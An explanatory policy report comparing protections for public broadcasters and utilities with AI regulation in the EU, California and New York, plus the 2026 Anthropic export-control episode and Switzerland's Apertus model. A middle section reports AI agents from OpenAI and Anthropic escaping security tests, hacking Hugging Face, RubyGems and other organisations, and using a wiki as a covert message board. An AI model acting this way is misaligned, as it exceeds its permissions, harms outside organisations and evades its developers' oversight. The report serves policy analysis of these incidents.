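Public ownership alone would not have exposed the sewage problem. Scotland kept its water public, but for years Scottish Water monitored only a small fraction of the overflows that can release sewage into rivers. English water companies had monitors on all of theirs by the end of 2023 because the government required it.

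### Flint's water

Flint, Michigan, owned its water system, but in 2014 its voters did not control it. The city was close to bankruptcy, and state law let the governor put an emergency manager in charge instead of the mayor and council. Michigan's voters had repealed an earlier version of that law in November 2012. Legislators passed a replacement the next month and attached spending to it, which prevented another referendum under the state constitution.

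In April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and switched to water from the Flint River, to save money until a new pipeline was ready. The state's environment department wrongly told the city that it could wait before adding chemicals to stop the water corroding its pipes, and the river water stripped lead from them. A General Motors factory stopped using the supply that October because it was rusting engine parts, but officials kept telling residents it was safe to drink.

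The city council voted 7 to 1 in March 2015 to return to Detroit's water. The emergency manager refused.

People outside the chain of command forced the change. A resident, LeeAnne Walters, had her water tested, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a warning that reached the press. Engineers from Virginia Tech sampled hundreds of homes. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, used hospital records to show that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease during the 18 months on river water had killed at least 12 people.

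Victims later won a settlement of $626 million, $600 million of it from the state. Nobody went to prison. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that prosecutors had used an improper procedure to charge the former governor, Rick Snyder, and other officials, and courts then dismissed the cases.

Flint was a failure of accountability more than of capture, since no company bribed anyone there and no narrow group made a fortune. The state ran the city while a state department judged whether the city's water was safe. A government that both owned and certified an AI model would have the same reason to believe its own assurances. Flint's residents could at least fill a bottle from the tap and send it to a laboratory, but users could test a public chatbot independently only if the government let outsiders examine it freely and publish the results.

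### Poland's public television

Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election and took control of the state broadcaster, TVP. A law that took effect in January 2016 ended the terms of TVP's managers and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. The minister chose Jacek Kurski, a former politician from the party. Parliament then created a National Media Council, on which the party had a majority, to make later appointments. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that excluding the older broadcasting regulator from the appointments was unconstitutional, but the government left the new system in place.

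TVP also depended on the government for money. Many households did not pay the licence fee, so parliament made up the shortfall with grants, which reached about 2 billion zloty (roughly $500 million) in 2020. International observers reported after the 2020 and 2023 elections that TVP had favoured the government.

Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election but could not reform the public broadcasters through legislation. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto any bill, and the coalition lacked the votes to override him. The new culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used company law instead. He dismissed TVP's managers on 19 December 2023, acting as the representative of its only shareholder, the state. Technicians took TVP's news channel off the air, and opposition politicians occupied the building. When Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, Sienkiewicz placed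 them in liquidation, a procedure for closing companies, but they kept broadcasting.

Courts disagreed about whether the minister could lawfully use the state's shareholder power to take control of TVP, and some Polish human rights lawyers who had condemned the old TVP also doubted the method. The minister's defenders replied that the previous appointments had themselves been unconstitutional. Both legal arguments have force, but the practical objection is clearer, because a later government could use the same power to take TVP back in a day.

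TVP was still in liquidation in June 2026, when a member of the broadcasting regulator predicted that a law ending the liquidation would soon reach the president, according to Press.pl's *Nowa ustawa medialna pod koniec lipca na biurku prezydenta Karola Nawrockiego* (2026). A month later the outlet reported in *Projekt ustawy medialnej na razie nie trafi do parlamentu* that the bill would not reach parliament in the foreseeable future. In August the regulator accused the European Commission of omitting facts about public media that the regulator had supplied for the Commission's rule-of-law report, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *KRRiT uderza w raport Komisji Europejskiej* (2026).

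### Hungary's public media

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party captured Hungary's public media by using rules that are supposed to protect independence. After winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it created a Media Council whose members parliament elects to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote. These requirements normally stop a government from packing a board, but a party that holds two-thirds of parliament can fill every council seat alone, and the long terms keep its appointees in place after it loses an election.

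The government also moved the staff and property of the public broadcasters and the state news agency, MTI, into one state-funded organisation, MTVA. In a recording that journalists published in 2020, an MTVA editor told staff that the organisation did not support the opposition. During the 2022 campaign, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister a single five-minute slot.

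Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026 and won a two-thirds majority of its own. MTI's journalists immediately demanded their editorial independence back, according to Јаковљевић's *Мађарску чека највећа медијска реформа у савременој историји* (2026). Unlike Tusk, Magyar could pass the laws he wanted. Parliament passed a reform on 23 June, and the managers of the public media lost their posts four days later, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026).

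The reform splits up MTVA and makes MTI a separate agency again. According to InternetUA's *Мадяр реформує ЗМІ і ліквідує медійну імперію Орбана* (2026), a new committee will oversee the broadcasters' work and finances, with equal numbers of members from the government and opposition sides as well as independent journalists. The new managers will be chosen through open competitions, though the culture minister runs the transition. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarn startet Expertenforum zur Reform der öffentlich-rechtlichen Medien* (2026) reported that in late July the government was still collecting experts' advice for the future head of the system.

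Equal seats are the most promising change, because no party can fill them alone however well it does in an election, but they could produce deadlock. Like Orbán's system, the reform comes from a law that one party could pass without anyone else's votes, so the next party with a two-thirds majority could undo it.

### The end of federal money for American public broadcasting

In 1967 Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit organisation, to shield public broadcasting in the United States from politicians. The corporation passed federal money on to local radio and television stations. The president appointed its nine directors to staggered six-year terms with Senate approval, and no more than five could belong to one party. From the 1970s Congress also approved the money two years ahead, so that a president angry about a programme could not quickly retaliate.

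President Trump tested each of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's protections in 2025. In April he tried to dismiss three of its directors, and the corporation sued to keep them. In May he ordered it to stop funding NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias, and that order also led to lawsuits. He succeeded in cutting the corporation's funding through Congress. An ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, but the law allows Congress to cancel approved spending by a simple majority if the president asks. The Senate voted 51 to 48 to withdraw about $1.1 billion, the corporation's funding for the next two years, and the House agreed by 216 to 213.

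The corporation began closing the following month, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) describes the stations a year after the law as inventive and anxious. South Dakota's public broadcaster laid off Lori Walsh and cancelled her public affairs show, then brought her back as a podcaster after listeners sent money. Donations help rural stations least, because those stations depended more on federal money and have fewer listeners to ask.

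Unlike the governments of Poland and Hungary, Trump did not take over the public broadcasters. Local stations and private organisations own the American system, so there was no national newsroom to seize. This kept the government from dictating the news, but it did not prevent Congress from ending the funding. The equivalent for public AI would be several universities or states running their own models with federal money. Those models would be hard to capture, but the government could easily close them by withdrawing the money.

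### The BBC's charter and licence fee

Britain's public broadcaster, the BBC, has lasted a century without anything like the takeover of TVP, though people disagree about how independent it is. A royal charter, which usually runs for about ten years, sets out its duties and how it is governed. Ministers in effect choose the chair and four other members of its 14-person board, and the board chooses the rest, including the director-general, who runs the organisation. Households that watch live television or use the BBC's streaming service pay a licence fee, so the BBC does not depend on a yearly vote in Parliament. The communications regulator Ofcom handles complaints about its programmes, and the National Audit Office examines its spending.

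Governments have put pressure on the BBC mainly through the licence fee, which they set. In 2010 ministers froze it for six years and made the BBC pay for the World Service, after negotiations that lasted only days. In 2015 they passed on to the BBC the cost of free licences for people over 75. In 2022, when inflation was high, they froze the fee for another two years. None of these decisions dictated what the BBC broadcast, but each reminded its managers that the government controlled their income.

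Appointments are the BBC's other weak point. Richard Sharp resigned as chair in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not properly disclosed his part in arranging a loan guarantee for Boris Johnson, the prime minister whose government appointed him. In November 2025 the director-general, Tim Davie, resigned after a leaked memo criticised how the BBC had edited a speech by President Trump. Some people blamed a board member with Conservative links for escalating the dispute, and others thought the BBC was answering for a real error. Newspapers could report the dispute and the BBC itself covered it at length, which Hungarian state television would not have done under Orbán.

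The BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027, and the government's review of it drew more than 110,000 public responses, according to the British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*. The group campaigns for a permanent BBC free of government influence. Its proposal would end the charter renewal held every decade, when the BBC most needs ministers' goodwill but the public can also most easily demand changes.

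Falling licence fee payments make this charter review more dangerous for the BBC than earlier ones, and the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) warns of managed decline. MPs on the committee want a lower fee that covers more than television, according to Moss's *BBC licence fee costs should reduce and cover more than TV* (2026). The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) says that ministers must fund any new duties or accept that the BBC will do less elsewhere.

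Extending the current BBC licence fee to streaming would raise another £1.6 billion a year, according to an estimate by the research firm Ampere Analysis in Priestley's *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion* (2026). The fee now brings in about £3.8 billion. If everyone who became liable paid, the BBC could keep its present income with a fee about 30% lower, roughly £127 instead of £180. Hibbs's *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (2026) reports that a petition against a streaming fee had about 600,000 signatures when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the government had not decided.

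### Which protections held

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who funds it, and for how long | Who can inspect it | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's utility commission | Governor, from a shortlist, for staggered five-year terms | Charges on utilities, through the state budget | Courts, state auditors, federal investigators | Disclosure of the chairman's past payments |
| Ofwat | Ministers | Yearly fees from water companies | Parliament, National Audit Office | Control of company debt |
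| Flint's water system, 2014–15 | Governor, through an emergency manager | Customers' bills | State environment department, EPA | The elected council's powers |
| Poland's TVP, 2016–23 | A council with a ruling-party majority | Licence fee and yearly state grants | Broadcasting regulator, state auditors | Managers' terms of office |
| Hungary's public media, 2010–26 | A council that two-thirds of parliament elects for nine years | State budget, yearly | State auditors and the same council | Opposition seats on the council |
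| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | President and Senate, for staggered six-year terms | Congress, two years ahead | Congress, an inspector general | Money already approved |
| BBC | Ministers choose 5 of 14 board members | Licence fee, in settlements lasting several years | Ofcom, National Audit Office | The value of the fee |

Multi-year funding protects a public body best when politicians need more than a bare majority, or someone else's consent, to cancel it. Germany has stronger protection of this kind than the United States or Britain. An independent commission calculates how much public broadcasters need, and the 16 states must normally set the household fee to match. When Saxony-Anhalt blocked a rise of 86 cents a month in 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court imposed it the next year. Even so, the states did not pass the next recommended rise on time, and the broadcasters went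 back to court.

Staggered appointments slow down a government that obeys the rules, but Poland's parliament passed a law ending everyone's term. Staggering would work better if a constitution protected it, or if each side appointed half of the board. Ohio also needed a rule requiring candidates to publish every payment they had received from the industry over the previous few years. A public AI developer would need that rule as much as a regulator would, because its managers would choose which companies' chips and cloud services to buy.

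The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law whose main provisions took effect in August 2025, combines several of these protections. Member states must choose the heads and boards of public broadcasters through open and transparent procedures and give them terms long enough to make them independent in practice. A government may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, under criteria already set in law, and they can challenge the decision in court. Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable, and an independent body must monitor compliance with these rules.

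The act does not say how many years a term or a budget must last, and the European Commission can enforce it only by taking a government to court, which often takes years. Hungary's reform is an awkward early test of the act. Ending every manager's term at once is hard to call exceptional, but leaving Orbán's appointees in office would have preserved the capture the act is meant to prevent. Governments could avoid this dilemma by writing strong rules before the first appointments, when nobody knows who will benefit from them. Most countries are still at that stage with public AI.

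Outside inspection did the most to expose wrongdoing but seldom came in time to prevent it. In Ohio the evidence came from federal agents, whom state politicians could not stop. In Flint it came from a hospital and a university, and in Hungary from a leaked recording. Financial auditors alone would have missed much of this. Outside testers of a public AI model would also need to see its standing instructions and a record of who changed them. Publishing the model's weights would go further, because a government could not withdraw copies that researchers had already downloaded.

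## How rules for private AI developers have worked so far

The European Union, three American states and the White House have tried to control private AI developers without owning them. The EU and the states passed laws that make developers examine and disclose the risks of their models. The White House used its existing power over exports, and in June 2026 this took two of the world's most capable models offline for about two weeks.

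### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025 it has covered developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All these developers must document each model for regulators and for companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation unless the model is among the most advanced.

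Developers of the most advanced models must also look for and reduce large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. They have to protect these models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers signed it. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code went further than the law.

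The EU has postponed the rules that would help individuals most, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI such as choosing job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets a loan. Companies will have to test these systems, keep a person in charge of them and explain decisions to the people they harm. According to the European Commission, an amending law called the AI Omnibus moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a job applicant rejected by an automated system must rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

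### The Commission's powers and its first requests

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out what it can now do:

- demand documents and information
- test a model itself, or have outsiders test it, and demand the access this needs
- order a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU
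- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers. Before restricting a model, it normally holds a formal dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. It describes informal talks as its first choice and these powers as a fallback.

Reports differ on when the Commission first used these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), which reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Some accounts give 1 September, but that was the day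 the Commission confirmed it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions.

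The copyright requests show that a duty achieves little without a penalty. By January 2026, leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their training data, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, had published detailed ones. A company that ignores a second formal request now risks a fine, so the next round of summaries will be a fairer test of the law.

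Regulators may also have gained better access to models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), EU officials had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers probably helped, but they don't fully explain the access, because Anthropic had offered it to the agency before August and OpenAI had already opened a new model to the Commission.

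The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the unit enforcing the rules on advanced models had 36 people when the powers began. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counted slightly more than 40. Either figure works out to about one person for each company that received a request in August. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

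### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a security test and hacked into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The European Commission was talking to both companies by the end of the month. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient.

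Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly covers the incidents and that the law's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the Office would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

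The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption is broad, but the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of those models. That duty makes little sense if the Act covers nothing that happens during development. It is harder to apply to an experimental model that the company has never sold, and the courts may have to decide whether it does apply. If Scannell is right, the hacks fell into a gap in the rules of the kind that Hart and colleagues describe.

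Incident reporting has been uneven. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but not after they attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May. Outside researchers disclosed the attack in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes the Commission confirming that it had received no formal report, and adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The code of practice is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

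On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. When the October inquiry became public, the Commission had not concluded that either company broke the law. The Trump administration's threats of tariffs over EU fines on American technology companies may make the Commission cautious.

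### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
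- publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- give employees a safe way to report dangers

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they know most about the risks. The law also makes them publish the evidence and gives officials some power to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

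OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before SB 53, and the law's main addition was a penalty for breaking them. A watchdog tried to use it almost at once. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows the weakness of letting companies write their own rules, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. The law still has an advantage over voluntary promises, because the watchdog could ask the attorney general to enforce a published text.

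New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It has a similar scope but gives developers less time to report incidents, 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the largest developers and publish yearly reports. Illinois has since passed a law that also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

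The table compares the maximum penalties. The last column uses OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of about $13 billion and assumes one violation that lasts a year.

| Law | Status | Maximum penalty | For $13 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher | $390 million |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
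| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million |
| Schatz-Warner bill in the US Senate | Proposed | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million |

A company with $13 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 40 minutes. A $1 million fine can embarrass such a company, but it would not wipe out the profit from a violation.

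### Why SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hacks

The state decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is injured or killed
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
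- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

The hack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Only the fourth kind could cover an incident without injuries or huge losses, and it applies only when an AI deceives its developer. It doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers without deceiving its own developer.

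A law meant to give early warning should cover near misses, because they are much more common than disasters and regulators learn from them what to look for. According to Ziosi's report, California must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. In November 2026 the report still treated basic questions as open, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports.

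Older laws reached further than the new one. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI over the hack under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI called the case completely without merit. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny.

### The federal order against state laws

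In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI separately. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order made exceptions for some subjects, including child safety. Its supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

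An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress had already declined to block state AI rules in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

On 24 September 2026, Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). Like Senator Sanders's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

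### Two weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In mid-June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models: Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Officials said they feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes what followed.

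The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Chipmakers were familiar with this kind of rule because export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but the rule worked poorly for a service open to the general public. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

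About a week later the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had eased, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide. It promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

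The episode is the strongest evidence so far that a government can control AI quickly without owning it. The EU took about three months after the July hacks to open a public inquiry, and an American electricity company typically waits nine months for a decision on its prices. The People's Policy Project argued that ownership gives a government faster and more precise control than regulation. The Anthropic order was as fast as any action a shareholder could have taken, but it was far from precise. It shut out hospitals and students along with hostile hackers, whereas a director on Anthropic's board could have asked for better safeguards before release.

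This happened quickly partly because American export-control law exempts most decisions from public consultation and ordinary court review. The administration did not have to publish its evidence, and customers who lost the service had no hearing. Anthropic had little choice but to negotiate.

The motive is disputed. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not like the government being able to turn off its products. The administration therefore had a grievance and a means of pressure, but this does not show that the security concern was false. Jailbreaks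 are a real problem, and the promises Anthropic made were about security, not surveillance or weapons. Other AI companies could not tell from the public record which explanation was right, so they had reason to avoid offending the administration.

### What the rules do for access

The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not set prices or require developers to serve anyone or treat similar customers alike. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator recommends neutrality rules, but these remain a proposal. Competition has brought prices down, with little contribution from regulators.

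A few provisions indirectly help more people benefit from AI. The AI Act requires developers to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do, which helps small firms choose a supplier. It also places lighter duties on developers of open models, which helps people who cannot pay for commercial ones. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing centre, CalCompute, though that would be public ownership rather than regulation.

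Regulation can also reduce access. The June order made access depend on nationality and then on a list of approved organisations. A recall under the AI Act would leave Europeans without a model that everyone else could use. Developers sometimes hold products back before a regulator acts. In 2024 Meta kept some versions of its Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Such losses could be worth accepting for a dangerous model, but nobody in the process is responsible for the customers who lose the service, whereas a utility commission must consider whether customers keep their electricity.

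### What outsiders can now learn

Accountability has improved most through disclosure. Anyone can read the large developers' safety frameworks and their reports on new models, and compare them with what the companies do. EU rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data, although many of the summaries are poor. The rules also now require chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

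Much of the rest is known only to the company and the regulator. The Commission did not name the companies it wrote to in August or publish their answers. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies. The public learned of the RubyGems attack from independent researchers, and of most details of the EU inquiry from journalists.

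Challenging a decision is harder than learning about one. The AI Office has opened an online tool where anyone can complain about an AI system it supervises, another for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. But unlike consumer groups in American electricity cases, complainants cannot question the company's witnesses or see its files. Under SB 53, a person harmed by a model cannot sue for a breach of the law and must persuade the attorney general to act.

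Changing a decision is even harder. No published case yet shows a developer altering or withdrawing a model because a member of the public complained under these laws. The public had no part in the process that led to the one large change, the suspension of Fable and Mythos. Groups outside government have some influence on the EU's enforcement through a forum that can only advise. Its members elected two chairs in November 2026, one from a civil rights organisation and one from a company, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

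### Lobbying and weakened laws

The argument that industry has captured AI regulation is strongest in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Many technology companies and investors opposed it, as did eight of California's members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

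Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the duty of care and the shutdown rule, and legislators removed outside audits before passing it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Newsom said he rejected the earlier bill because it judged models by their size instead of their danger, so it could miss risky small models and give the public a false sense of security. After the Hugging Face hack, Wiener said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

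SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to report the hack. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. People could have disputed whether one break-in raised that risk enough. The lack of this requirement made little practical difference here because OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, but it would matter more with a company that preferred not to disclose.

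New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. The original bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored it, still presented the result as a defeat for the companies that had tried to block it.

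In Europe, nearly 50 chief executives asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. In September, 31 non-governmental organisations asked the Commission not to delay the rules, but in November it proposed a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses. It did not propose delaying the rules on general-purpose models, which the executives had also wanted to pause. The Commission also had a public reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The companies seem to have influenced the Commission, but this does not prove that it put them ahead of the public.

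### Campaign money and changes of job

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025. Meta reported more than $26 million, much of it on matters other than AI. Commitments to campaign spending have been larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it wanted a single national set of rules. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

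The industry is divided, which makes Stigler's theory harder to apply. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic answered that most of SB 53's duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the law could not be a way to keep out start-ups. That answer is convincing for SB 53, but a future licensing law without such an exemption would deserve more suspicion.

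The small number of experts in the field creates a less obvious risk of conflicts of interest. Ziosi's report on how to implement SB 53 lists where its contributors went afterwards. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the state study behind the law, is now at Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, moved to the California office that receives the incident reports. None of this is improper, and the report disclosed it. The case of Ohio's utility commission shows why such disclosure should be compulsory for the officials who enforce the law.

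## How publicly owned AI has worked so far

The new AI laws make companies disclose more, but they do little about who can use AI or what it costs. Some governments have tried to widen access by funding public models and computing centres. Most of these programmes started after 2022, and few have many users outside universities.

A public body has less control over an AI model it owns than over a power station it owns, because it usually lets anyone download, change and sell the model. It controls the next version but not the copies already in use.

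### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is the best-documented public model. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Swisscom (2025), the majority state-owned telephone company, reports that Martin Jaggi of EPFL called it a blueprint for a trustworthy and sovereign model at the launch.

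Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, accepts images, can reason before answering, and can take in several hundred pages at once, four times as much as before, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

The Apertus team continued training its 2025 models instead of starting again (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The team trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 2,048 Nvidia chips at a time, about 1% of the number xAI had in one data centre at the end of 2024. The whole project received 9 million chip-hours on CSCS's Alps supercomputer. If renting a chip costs $2 to $3 an hour, that time was worth $18 million to $27 million, not counting salaries. Other scientists also use Alps, and for about two weeks one of their jobs needed the entire machine, so the team had to train at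 night and on weekends.

Xu and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version against other models that anyone can download. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning modes switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | K2-V2 (70B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
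| Graduate science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

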